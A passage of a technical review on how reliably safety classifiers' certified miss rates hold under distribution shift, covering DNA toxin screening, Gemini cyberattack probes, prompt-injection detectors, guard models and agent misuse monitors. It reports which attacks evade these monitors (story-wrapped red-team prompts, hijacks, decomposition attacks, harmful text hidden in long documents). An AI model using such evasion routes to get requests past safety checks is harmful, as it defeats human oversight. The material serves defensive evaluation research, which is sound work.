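The more general bound is looser. A swap changes two places in the list, so for independent examples Barber and colleagues bound each term by 2d − d², where d is the total variation between one source example and one deployment example. In the normal example with a deployment mean of 1.5, d is 0.197 and the ceiling is about 40%, while the direct argument gives 24.7%. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, close this gap by proving that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance alone is enough if the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution and the new score is an independent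 draw from another.

They also construct a case where the total variation bound is useless. One hundred calibration scores sit at fixed, evenly spaced points, and the new score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its continuous distribution gives each fixed point zero probability, so every total variation distance is 1 and the bound allows an error of almost 200 percentage points. Yet as a group, the calibration scores match the new score's distribution almost perfectly. With a slightly stricter cutoff, the bound based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance allows an error of only 1.5 percentage points.

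Barber and colleagues prove a matching limit in the other direction. If no scores are tied, a small mismatch can't make a method much more cautious than intended either. Whether the method will be too cautious or not cautious enough "cannot be determined in advance" without further assumptions. In their example, prediction intervals cover too little if the data become noisier after calibration and too much if the data become less noisy.

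Their experiment on Australian electricity data shows an error of the first kind. Standard conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 85.2% of 3,444 measurements of power transfers between two states. Shuffling the same measurements into random order, which makes them exchangeable, raised coverage to 89.9%. The order of the data therefore accounts for nearly all of the shortfall, most of which arose in a long middle stretch when the transfers were more erratic.

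### A multiplicative limit

An additive error of even a few points swamps a 1% target. A limit on the density ratio gives a guarantee that shrinks with the target. Suppose no harmful input is more than Γ times as common among deployment positives as among source examples. Then the inputs that the filter misses are, taken together, at most Γ times as common in deployment, and

F_Q(τ) ≤ Γ × F_P(τ).

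The average miss rate in deployment is at most Γα. If Γ is 2, a certified rate of 5% becomes a bound of 10%, and 1% becomes 2%. The total variation could then be as high as 0.5, and adding that to the certified rates would give bounds of 55% and 51%.

Barber and colleagues prove a limit of this type for contaminated calibration data. If a fraction ε of the examples comes from an arbitrary source and the rest are genuine draws from the deployment distribution, the miss rate is at most α/(1 − ε). For example, suppose 20% of the prompts in a synthetic set are ones that no user would send and the other 80% match real requests. In the worst case, all the artificial prompts score high, so every miss that the threshold allows falls on the realistic ones. With α = 5%, the true miss rate is then 5%/0.8, or 6.25%. Unrealistic examples can therefore raise the miss rate only by a limited amount, as long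 as the realistic ones remain well represented.

Leaving a type of harmful request out of the source examples entirely is worse. If 4% of real harmful requests use a cipher and no source example does, the density ratio for those requests is infinite and the multiplicative limit gives no bound. The additive limit still works, and it is 9% here. The filter may miss all of the ciphered requests and 5% of the others, for an overall miss rate of 8.8%.

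Rare kinds of harm cause a similar problem even when the source includes them. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) describes a deployment distribution that matches the source except for a fixed share concentrated in one small region. As the region shrinks, the total variation barely changes while the density ratio grows without limit. Suppose 4% of real harmful requests switch to a topic that accounts for one source example in 1,000. The density ratio for that topic is about 41. Multiplying the certified 5% by 41 gives more than 100%, so the multiplicative limit doesn't rule out any miss rate. The additive ceiling is again about 9%.

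Only inputs that score below the threshold are misses, so a developer can apply the ratio limit to those scores alone. In the normal example with a deployment mean of 2.5, scores below 0.355 are never more than 0.39 times as common in deployment as in the source. This caps the miss rate at 1.9%, close to the true 1.6%, and correctly shows that the mismatch lowers the rate. With a deployment mean of 1.5, the ratio rises without limit as scores fall, so no finite Γ can bound it.

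All of these limits depend on a number that describes the deployment positives. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating total variation impractical without access to the densities. Hasan makes a rare attempt to estimate it for a safety application, a screener for synthetic DNA orders, and reports the resulting ceilings.

### The DNA screener's ceilings

Hasan drew 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public protein database. For each of the ten withheld families, Hasan trained the screener on 70% of the remaining proteins and calibrated it on the other 30%, which left 51 to 58 toxins for setting the threshold. With so few, a 5% target allows one miss among the calibration toxins, so the threshold is their second-lowest score. For exchangeable toxins, the certified rate is therefore between 3.4% and 3.8%, below the 5% target.

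The hazard rating averages the scores of five language models after dropping the highest and lowest. The text comparison measures how closely a protein's database entry resembles the entries of known toxins. Combined with sequence similarity, these signals flagged every withheld toxin and one of 276 harmless proteins.

A withheld family is not exchangeable with the calibration toxins, so Hasan adds a shift term and reports α + TV as the ceiling. This form is correct for independent draws, by the direct argument above. Hasan estimated the shift as the total variation (TV) between 50-bin histograms of the calibration and test scores. The estimates ran from 0.19 to 0.44, giving ceilings of 24% to 49%. The limit in the last column below needs no shift term. It is the highest true miss rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no misses among that many independent draws from the family.

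| Withheld family | Toxins tested | Estimated total variation | Hasan's ceiling | Limit from zero misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit vipers | 29 | 0.19 | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| Cone snails | 22 | 0.30 | 34.5% | 12.7% |
| Buthid scorpions | 21 | 0.23 | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Tarantulas | 13 | 0.36 | 40.9% | 20.6% |
| Sea snakes and relatives | 11 | 0.20 | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Cobras and relatives | 10 | 0.23 | 27.9% | 25.9% |
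| Sea anemones | 10 | 0.43 | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| True vipers | 9 | 0.41 | 46.1% | 28.3% |
| Recluse spiders | 8 | 0.37 | 41.7% | 31.2% |
| Wolf spiders | 5 | 0.44 | 49.4% | 45.1% |

For every family, counting misses gives a lower limit than the shift term does. The method is awkward because its total variation estimate uses the scores of the withheld toxins, and anyone who has those scores already knows how many the screener missed.

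The estimate is also unreliable, and Hasan describes it as a coarse approximation, not an upper bound. Small samples inflate it. If the true scores were spread evenly over ten bins, five test scores could occupy at most five of them, so the measured distance from the true distribution would be at least 0.5 even with no shift. The smallest family has the highest estimate in the table and the largest has the lowest, as sampling noise would tend to produce. But a histogram hides differences within a bin, so the true distance could be larger than the estimate.

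The clean record is limited evidence. A screener with a true miss rate of 13% would still catch all five wolf-spider toxins half the time. Pooling all 138 toxins gives an upper limit of about 2% on the miss rate, but that limit applies only to a mixture of these ten families. For a prediction about an eleventh family, the sample size is closer to ten. Even if the ten were a random sample of families, no misses in any of them would be compatible with misses in up to a quarter of families tested this way. Variants of the screener did miss some toxins. Without the text comparison, the screener missed two of the 29 toxins (6.9%) in its worst family. That result would not be unusual if the true miss rate were 5%, which would produce at least two misses about 43% of the time.

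The hazard label may also leak into two of the signals, because the language models and the text comparison both receive the protein's database keywords, and the keyword "Toxin" defines a hazard in this test. A customer trying to obtain a toxin would presumably not label it as one, and Hasan leaves attempts to deceive the screener out of scope.

### Why the similarity-only screen flagged everything

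The similarity-only screen failed because of its calibration scores. It scores a protein by its best match among the training toxins, counting shared fragments of five amino acids. Toxins from unrelated animals may share almost none. At most one calibration toxin can score below the threshold, so two calibration toxins with no close relative in the training set are enough to lower the threshold to the bottom of the scale. Unrelated harmless proteins score no lower than that, so the screen flags them all.

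The certificate held in this case because the screener flagged everything, so it could not miss a threat from any family. The result may exaggerate the weakness of real screening, since Hasan's fragment count is a minimal stand-in for the alignment tools that DNA companies use, and those companies don't publish their procedures.

### Is a certificate with a large shift term worth having?

Hasan argues that the ceilings are "not vacuous" because they keep the expected miss rate below about one half for every family. This is less impressive when compared with chance, since a screener that flagged a random half of orders would have a 50% miss rate on any distribution, without any calibration. That screener would also flag half of the harmless orders, which Hasan's does not, so a proven 49% ceiling with very few false alarms would still be somewhat informative. But the ceiling is only as reliable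 as the estimate of total variation used to compute it.

Paul and Kuchibhotla are more sceptical of such corrected guarantees, calling their practical utility in conformal prediction "debatable", though they find the theory interesting. The correction would vanish as the calibration set grows only if the two distributions also moved closer together, and collecting more data does not bring them closer.

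Hasan's main recommendation concerns the number of labelled toxins, which Hasan concludes is the obstacle to certified screening because a 0.1% target needs at least 999. That is right for families like those already in the calibration set. For a new family, if the shift stayed the same, eighteen times as much data would lower the ceilings from Hasan's inequality by only five percentage points, to about 19% to 44% instead of 24% to 49%.

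Barber and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that the result is meaningless when the bound is extremely large, and that no method can guarantee coverage for data completely unlike the calibration set. They value the theorem because it explains why conformal methods often still work when their assumptions are mildly violated, and because rough knowledge of how the data drift can be enough to keep the error small. On this view, the shift term should come from knowledge about the application. A developer with good evidence that at most 2% of harmful requests arrive by a route the collection missed, and that the rest resemble the collected ones, could defend a ceiling of 7% without estimating any score distribution. The developer could instead subtract the shift term from the target in advance as a safety margin, but this is impossible once the term exceeds the target.

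Measured total variation is also a poor predictor of how badly a threshold will do. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies limits on the tool calls that language models make, compared the measured shift with the rate at which frozen thresholds led to violations. The correlation was 0.19 for a single threshold and 0.10 for a set of separate ones. We would expect a weak correlation in theory, because shifts of the same size can raise the miss rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. For thresholds tested on an unfamiliar set of tools, the paper reports observed compliance and does not extend the original certificate to those results.

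## How much do measured miss rates change with the source of the examples?

One filter at one threshold missed 2.4% of the harmful prompts in one test set and 42.5% of those in another. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured these rates at Google DeepMind and reported them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The filter detects cyberattack requests sent to Gemini, Google's language model. It is a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations Gemini already computes while processing a prompt, so it takes far less compute than running a second language model on every prompt.

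The researchers chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. The only harmful prompts in that data were short attacks. They applied the same threshold to five sets of harmful prompts that were not in the training or validation data. The table gives the miss rates of their selected probe, an older probe design, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge each request.

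| Harmful test set | How it was made | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled them | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Long-context attacks | Researchers placed harmful requests before, after or within huge amounts of code | 3.0% | 6.1% | 87.9% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic conversations that start innocently and turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% | 35.9% |
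| Known jailbreaks | Researchers applied published jailbreak techniques to the short attacks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Automated red-team prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro worked each short attack into a story | 42.5% | 20.7% | 43.4% |

The last two sets disguise requests from the first, so the kind of cyberattack barely changes between them. The published jailbreaks made the requests easier for the selected probe to catch, perhaps because the added text looks suspicious in itself. The stories made the requests much harder to catch. Chance can't explain the difference, because sampling error with 431 red-team prompts is about five percentage points either way, and the gap between them and the short attacks is 34 points.

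Label errors could explain some of the gap. Kramár and colleagues suspect that mislabelled prompts account for part of the misses in their tests. Rewriting a request as a story could also make it harmless, although they used an automated rater to check that the answers were still harmful. Label errors could explain the whole gap only if about 37% of the red-team prompts were harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of a set of harmless cybersecurity questions. If 37% of the red-team prompts were harmless and Flash flagged them at the same rate, it could have flagged at most 68% of all the red-team prompts, but it flagged 79%.

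The overall miss rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks. If 90% of harmful requests are like the short attacks and 10% are like the red-team prompts, the selected probe misses 0.9 × 8.58% + 0.1 × 42.46%, or about 12%. With the proportions reversed, it misses about 39%. A developer who calibrated on the first mix and encountered the second in deployment would understate the miss rate by 27 points, even if the examples of each type were representative.

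These results also show how large the shift terms in the earlier limits would have to be. The 34-point gap means the total variation distance between the scores of the short attacks and those of the red-team prompts is at least 0.34. For a certified rate of 5%, the additive limit would then give a ceiling of at least 39%. The multiplicative limit would need a Γ of at least 4.9, which gives a ceiling of about 25%.

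In another version of the experiment, the researchers made the probe less sensitive by giving misses a fifth of their usual weight when they chose the threshold. The same probe design then missed 16.7% of the short attacks and 69.6% of the red-team prompts. The gap between the two miss rates grew from 34 percentage points to 53, although their ratio fell slightly, from 4.9 to 4.2.

### Equal on one source, far apart on another

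The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed 8.6% of the short attacks, but the probe missed twice as many of the red-team prompts as Gemini did. A developer whose only harmful examples were the short attacks would have considered the two equally sensitive.

The direction of the mismatch can also differ between classifiers. A certificate based on short attacks would have been far too optimistic for the older attention probe, which missed 88% of the long-context attacks, but conservative for the selected probe, which missed 3%. The older probe averages its evidence over the entire prompt, which may be almost a million tokens long (a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word), so a brief harmful request has little effect on the score. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

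Even the red-team prompts were not harder for every classifier. One variant that takes the highest-scoring tokens missed 8.4% of the short attacks but only 3.9% of the red-team prompts. This variant was unusable because it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, but its results show that we can't call a source "hard" without naming the classifier and the threshold.

### Frozen thresholds on prompt injections

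Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions for a language model in text the model will read, such as an email or a web page. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors for these attacks. For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of a set of harmless prompts, then used the same threshold for four kinds of attack. Because the detectors and thresholds didn't change, the differences in each detector's miss rate come entirely from the attacks.

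The larger version of Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta, missed 1.0% of jailbreaks, 53.2% of injections typed directly as prompts, and 21.7% of harmful instructions hidden in documents, such as scams. It did worst on "hijacks", missing 69.3% of them. These are hidden instructions that change the form of the model's output without asking for anything harmful, for example by making it reply in emoji. A developer who had certified the detector only on the jailbreaks could have reported a miss rate close to 1%.

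The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only 60 harmful hidden instructions, and its 150 hijacks used just five tricks, so the effective sample size may be much smaller than 150. All the host documents came from one benchmark. But the other two detectors, including one from a different company, also did best on jailbreaks and worst on hijacks.

The definition of harm changed the miss rate only slightly here. About two in five of the hidden instructions worked when Biswas tried them on two undefended language models, and a stricter policy might count only those as harmful. Prompt-Guard-2 missed 56% of all the hidden instructions, compared with 60% of those that worked on one model and 53% of those that worked on the other.

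Some of the failures came from the threshold alone. Biswas also used a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge. It missed 31% of the direct injections and 80.5% of the hijacks, yet a random hijack scored higher than a random harmless input 90.9% of the time (an AUC of 0.909). The threshold had been chosen for another kind of text, and most hijacks scored below it. Calibrating on hijacks would have lowered the threshold and caught many of those missed.

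Changing the threshold would not have fixed ProtectAI-v2, another of the three detectors. Its AUC on hijacks was 0.424, which is worse than guessing, so any threshold that catches at least 95% of the hijacks must also flag at least 1 − 0.424/0.95, or 55%, of the harmless documents. The calibration rule would still produce a valid certificate from hijack examples, but the filter would be nearly useless. For the judge model, the same calculation gives a minimum false-positive rate of only 4%.

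Calibration error, a common measure of score quality, barely reflects these failures. It is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and is unrelated to the calibration set. For Prompt-Guard-2 on the harmful hidden instructions, it was 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so a detector that gave every input an attack probability of zero would have done almost as well overall, with an error of 0.072.

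The figure of 0.907 reflects the average probability the detector gave these attacks, about 9%, and isn't a miss rate either. The detector still caught 78% of them because its threshold was 0.004. Low probabilities aren't a problem by themselves, since the calibration rule uses only the order of the scores.

How different the attacks look is also a poor guide to how the miss rate will change. Biswas trained a classifier that could distinguish the direct injections from each of the three other attack sets almost perfectly by their text. Every detector's miss rate was much lower on one of those sets, the jailbreaks, than on the direct injections. A developer who noticed that deployment prompts looked unfamiliar would therefore learn little about whether the miss rate had gone up or down.

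### Leaving one dataset out

A classifier may do well on a benchmark because it has learned to recognize where the examples came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifier was a linear model trained on the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, its AUC was 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, holding out each dataset in turn and training the classifier on the other 17. The AUC dropped to 0.912, which means the chance that a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

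Another linear classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using features extracted from the activations, and with 89.1% accuracy using the raw activations that the main classifier used. Several datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognizing one of these is enough to determine the label. However, this shortcut may not be the main cause of the drop. When Fomin removed the features that depended most on particular datasets, performance hardly changed, and Fomin doesn't claim that those features explain the drop.

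Miss rates can change a lot with the source of the examples. On Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to make a model reveal a secret password, the classifier missed 0.5% of new prompts when it had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 20.6% when it had trained on none. Miss rates can also differ widely between datasets with the same broad label. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but the classifier missed 9% of AdvBench and 57% of HarmBench when these datasets were left out of training.

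These numbers don't directly give a certificate's error, which depends on how one classifier behaves on two kinds of prompt. Each leave-one-out test trains a new classifier, so the two Mosscap rates compare different classifiers on the same kind of prompt. To measure the certificate's error, we would test the classifier trained without Mosscap on unused prompts from the other datasets and compare its miss rate with the 20.6%. The experiment still resembles a common situation, in which a developer trains and calibrates a classifier on the same few collections and then receives attacks unlike any of them. The calibration prompts could then score too high because they come from sources the classifier was trained on.

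Fomin's results also give some evidence of a threshold mismatch. The threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms ranged from 0.01 for some left-out datasets to 0.73 for another. The classifiers were again different each time, but the range suggests that a threshold chosen on one collection can be far from the best one for another.

Fomin tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta had already released, without retraining it. It missed 2.6% of plain harmful requests, 71.1% of jailbreaks and 84.8% of attempts to extract a password in a game. Part of this difference arises because Meta trained Llama Guard to recognize harmful content, and the password requests contain none. An operator who wanted to stop such requests would have a different Q from the one the classifier was built for.

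Miss rates can also differ widely between tests of the same attack type. Prompt-Guard-2 caught 99% of jailbreaks in Biswas's test but 48.5% in Fomin's. The two tests used different jailbreak collections and probably different thresholds. A certificate for "jailbreaks" would therefore need to name the collection used.

### Public benchmarks and newly written prompts

Calibrating on a public benchmark is also risky because the classifier may have been trained on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new prompts was 33.8%.

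These figures mix misses with false alarms, because 500 of the public prompts and 10 of the new ones were harmless. Young's other results imply that Qwen3Guard missed about 9% to 10% of the harmful public prompts and 64% to 71% of the harmful new ones. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how it handled the ten harmless new prompts.

Young suggests that public prompts may have leaked into the training data but doesn't claim to have shown it. Leakage would break the calibration rule, which requires examples unseen in training. A developer who uses another company's guard model may have no way to check for leakage. The new prompts also differed in style. Many presented a harmful aim as business or research, which would probably have made them harder even for a classifier that had never seen the public benchmarks.

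The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Young used only 145 new prompts and reports a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points. Young wrote the prompts to test kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed, so they are not a sample of what users send. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one prompt, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. This could be the start of a fraud or an ordinary question, and a guard model that looks for harmful content could reasonably let it through. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but the makers of the guard models might not agree with them.

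A guard model can lose little accuracy on new prompts and still perform poorly. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from IBM, lost only 6.5 points, but it started from 56.2% and misjudged about a third of the harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard fell from first place to fifth among the nine models for which Young reports both figures. A developer who chose a guard model by its public results might therefore have chosen a different one with examples from another source.

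### Monitors for AI agents

Comparisons between attack types can mislead when the harmless examples change too. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 synthetic records of AI agents at work to test misuse monitors. Some records contain prompt injections, and others contain decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into steps that each look innocent. One monitor, which read the whole conversation and rated how malicious the tasks were, had an AUC of 0.960 on decomposition attacks and 0.521 on injections, barely better than chance.

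This result probably reflects false alarms rather than a failure to notice injections. In the injection test, the "harmless" records also contain the malicious instruction, but the agent refuses to follow it. A monitor that reacts to malicious text will flag both kinds of record, and even at its strictest threshold this one flagged 63% of the refusals. Its miss rate on injections could be fairly low, so a certificate that covers only the miss rate might still hold after the change of attack, even if false alarms made the monitor unusable.

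When Pramod and colleagues asked the monitor to rate the agent's latest action instead, the AUC on injections rose to 0.985 and the AUC on decomposition attacks stayed at 0.952. With false alarms limited to 10%, the new version missed 5.7% of the decomposition attacks and 0.3% of the injections. Changing the monitor's instructions can therefore remove most of a gap that seemed to come from the attacks themselves. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each type of attack, so the miss rates don't show how a threshold set on one type would perform on the other.

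### The direction and size of the gaps

The next table shows the range of measured miss rates for classifiers that were not retrained between tests.

| Classifier | Study | Lowest miss rate | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected Gemini probe | Kramár and colleagues | 2.4% (known jailbreaks) | 42.5% (automated red-team prompts) |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | Biswas | 1.0% (jailbreaks) | 69.3% (hijacks) |
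| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | Biswas | 8.1% (jailbreaks) | 80.5% (hijacks) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Fomin | 2.6% (plain harmful requests) | 84.8% (password extraction) |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Young | 9–10% (public prompts) | 64–71% (new prompts) |

In every row, the lowest rate is for plain requests or material that was already public. The highest is for prompts that hide their purpose or fall outside what the classifier was designed to catch. Calibrating on the easier examples would therefore understate the miss rate on the harder ones. The error to expect in practice is smaller than the gaps in the table, because the two extremes in each row were chosen after the results were known. Real traffic might consist mostly of plain requests, and a certificate based on plain requests would then be nearly right.

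None of these five studies certified a miss rate on one source and then tested the threshold on a random sample of real harmful traffic. Kramár and colleagues had the closest setting, a filter for a deployed product, but they used real user traffic only for the harmless prompts. Young's public prompts include jailbreaks that people had used in earnest, but only those that someone had found and collected. None of the five experiments used ToxicChat, an earlier benchmark mentioned by Young that was drawn from real conversations between users and AI. The studies therefore measured gaps only between collected sets. The gap between any of these sets and the harmful requests that a deployed classifier receives could be smaller or larger than the gaps they measured.

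## Are synthetic harmful examples easier to catch than real ones?

Classifiers tend to catch generated prompts more often than prompts handwritten by researchers, but the gap varies between classifiers and sometimes reverses. The selected Gemini probe, for instance, missed 26% of synthetic multi-turn conversations but only 9% of the short attacks that experts had collected. The gap depends largely on how the generator works and who filters its output.

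### How a language model writes a calibration set

Waibl and colleagues published the full instructions behind the synthetic part of their BELLS-O benchmark. For most categories of harm, the steps are:

1. An uncensored language model from the Mistral family reads prompts that the researchers wrote by hand and groups them into 5 to 15 subtypes.
2. The model writes five new examples and turns the subtypes and examples into a set of instructions.
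3. Following those instructions, the same model writes prompts of 5 to 25 words in batches of 15. Each new batch comes with a list of all earlier prompts, which the model must not repeat or vary slightly. Four batches give 60 prompts.
4. After exact duplicates are gone, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picks the best 40. It rejects prompts that seem vague, trivial or implausible and keeps only one prompt per idea.
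5. The researchers confirm 30 of the 40 by hand.
6. A third model rewrites the prompts in more human wording.

Two categories needed larger quotas, so 380 of the benchmark's 1,100 harmful prompts are synthetic. The ban on repeats helps prevent families of near-identical variants, which reduce the effective sample size.

Other pipelines start from rules instead of examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each item on the list. Other steps then translate them, paraphrase them or wrap them in jailbreaks.

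### Where generated prompts depart from real ones

Waibl and colleagues kept only prompts with clearly visible harmful intent, but real attackers often have reason to hide theirs. Leaving out disguised requests, like leaving out borderline ones, can make the certified miss rate too low.

Generated prompts often have uniform grammar and lack the typos, fragments and slang of real messages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open safety classifier trained on synthetic data, was designed to counter this. Its technical report warns that a classifier trained on overly clean prompts learns the generator's writing patterns instead of the safety policy.

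**Missing context.** Each synthetic prompt in BELLS-O is a single short sentence, but a real request may sit inside a long document. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to translate 94 generated hateful passages. When Llama Guard 3 screened the bare passages, no model produced a harmful translation. The researchers then placed each passage, unchanged, among three ordinary news articles, and Qwen3 produced harmful translations in 78.7% of cases, so Llama Guard 3 must have let through at least that share. Screening the text in chunks of up to 300 words reduced the figure to 3.2%. A certificate based on the bare passages would therefore have greatly understated the miss rate on the full documents.

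The subtypes come from the researchers' own seed prompts, so a kind of misuse that none of them thought of may never appear. The instructions also don't allow any one subtype to dominate, whereas real misuse may be concentrated in a few popular requests. This could raise or lower the miss rate.

Pipelines for generating harmful text usually label every output as harmful, whatever the model wrote. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes translation models that refused to translate a harmful prompt, so a refusal could be stored with a harmful label. Harmless items like these usually make the certificate conservative, because the classifier passes them and each pass counts as a miss. Filtering the examples with a classifier can instead make the measured miss rate too low. Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model write 2,500 answers to harmful questions and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation API flagged,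 so the API's measured miss rate on the kept answers would be zero by construction. Two annotators agreed that all 400 of the kept answers they sampled were harmful, but this doesn't show how many of the 1,143 discarded answers were harmful too.

### When one generator supplies both training and calibration data

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on harmful prompts from one generator and harmless prompts from real users. The generator's phrasing then predicts the label, and the classifier can learn to raise the score of any prompt that has it. Calibration prompts from the same generator also get this increase, but real harmful requests don't. In the earlier example with normal scores, an increase of half a standard deviation would make the true miss rate 12.6% when the certified rate is 5%. Testing on held-out prompts from the generator doesn't reveal the problem, because they have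 the same phrasing.

Generating harmless examples with the same model weakens the shortcut, because the model's style then appears under both labels. Sharma and colleagues do this and also add harmless text from other sources. The classifier may still be more accurate on phrasing it was trained on, which would again make the certified miss rate too low.

Waibl and colleagues also had a related problem in their first evaluation. Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model they used as a judge, caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and came first by a wide margin. They were suspicious of this result because another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. They then added the rewriting step, using a model trained to turn Mistral's phrasing back into the phrasing of about 7,000 human-written prompts. Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other classifier's changed materially.

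The size of the effect is unclear. Only the 380 synthetic prompts had changed, so a three-point drop over all 1,100 prompts means about 33 extra misses among those 380, or at least 22 allowing for rounding. Yet in the final results Ministral missed only about 15 of the 380. The two evaluations used different setups, which may explain the discrepancy.

Human reviewers may be unable to see such a fingerprint. In an exploratory test by Waibl and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote harmless stories about a boy on a bicycle, some just after writing about a dangerous topic such as atomic weapons. A fresh copy of the model then had to say which of two stories seemed more threatening. It picked the one written after the dangerous topic in all ten scenarios, but did no better than chance when the earlier topic was bananas. The effect was weaker in Sonnet 4.6 and unreliable across other companies'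 models.

Published classifiers are often trained and tested on data from the same generator. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on mostly synthetic data and drew the test set from the same pipeline. Three annotators judged each test item, which improves the labels but doesn't change the style of the examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports WildGuard's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, as 88.9 on this test and 70.8 on the real conversations in ToxicChat. The shared pipeline is probably not the main reason for the drop, because Qwen3Guard-8B, from another developer, fell from 88.9 to 68.9 on the same tests. The two tests may also define harm differently.

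### The same classifiers on generated and other prompts

BELLS-O allows a fairly direct comparison because Waibl and colleagues ran 24 classifiers on its 380 synthetic prompts, 300 prompts they wrote by hand and 420 from public datasets. The table shows miss rates for six of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Hand-written | Public datasets | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.1% | 30.8% | 22.6% |
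| Llama Guard 4 | 48.0% | 19.4% | 26.4% |
| WildGuard | 15.0% | 3.3% | 6.1% |
| Ministral 3B | 10.3% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 9.0% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.2% | 33.1% | 48.2% |

The synthetic prompts were easier to catch than the other 720 prompts taken together for 20 of the 24 classifiers, and the median difference was 2.8 percentage points. Most of the individual differences are within the margin of error of three to six points. The classifiers were also all tested on the same prompts, so their results aren't independent evidence.

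The synthetic prompts were easier than the hand-written ones for 23 of the 24 classifiers, by a median of about 9 points, but harder than the public ones for 17 of them, by a median of about 2 points. Pooling the hand-written and public prompts hides this difference. Classifiers may do well on public prompts because they trained on them. Replacing a public benchmark with synthetic prompts might therefore give a developer a slightly more cautious threshold, while replacing prompts written by the company's own experts would probably give a laxer one.

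Differences in topic account for roughly 1.4 points of the 9-point gap, judging by the average detection rate in each category. Classifiers caught harm to minors most often, and that category makes up 18% of the synthetic prompts but none of the hand-written ones.

The filter may explain more of the gap for some classifiers. Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the 40 best candidates in each category, has the largest gap, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the second largest. Waibl and colleagues accept that the filter may have favored prompts that are easy for Claude models to catch. At the other end of the scale, gpt-oss-20b missed far more of the synthetic prompts, but it gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the benchmark, so its rates are less reliable.

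None of these prompts come from deployment. The hand-written ones reflect what a few researchers thought of, and real requests could be easier or harder to catch.

### The 184 rewritten forum posts

Chu and colleagues took 200 real 4chan posts that the Moderation API had flagged as harmful, had uncensored language models rewrite them, and kept the 184 rewrites that the API still flagged. They then gave each original and its rewrite to nine language models as material for nine ordinary tasks, such as translation and summarizing, and counted how many tasks led to harmful output. The average counts for originals and rewrites were nearly the same. The largest difference was for Vicuna, which averaged 4.10 harmful outputs per original post and 4.01 per rewrite. Chu and colleagues report no significant differences and conclude that synthetic data were suitable for their experiments.

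That conclusion is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but it tells us little about a classifier's miss rate, because the experiment measured how language models respond to harmful material, not how a classifier scores it. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, and "no significant difference" can just mean that a test was too small. If a classifier missed 5% of the originals and 10% of the rewrites, and misses were unrelated within pairs, a standard test on 184 pairs would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

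A rewrite also keeps the target, grievance and details that the real author chose, so the comparison tests only whether a model's wording makes a difference. A generator that starts from a category name has to invent all of these, and could leave out whole kinds of abuse.

Because of how the examples were selected, the Moderation API flagged every original and every retained rewrite, so its miss rate is zero for both. The informative cases are the 16 rewrites that it stopped flagging. If they were still harmful, rewriting made 8% of the posts harder for it to catch. But some may have become harmless, and others may have been close to the flagging threshold before rewriting.

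### Evidence from other kinds of test

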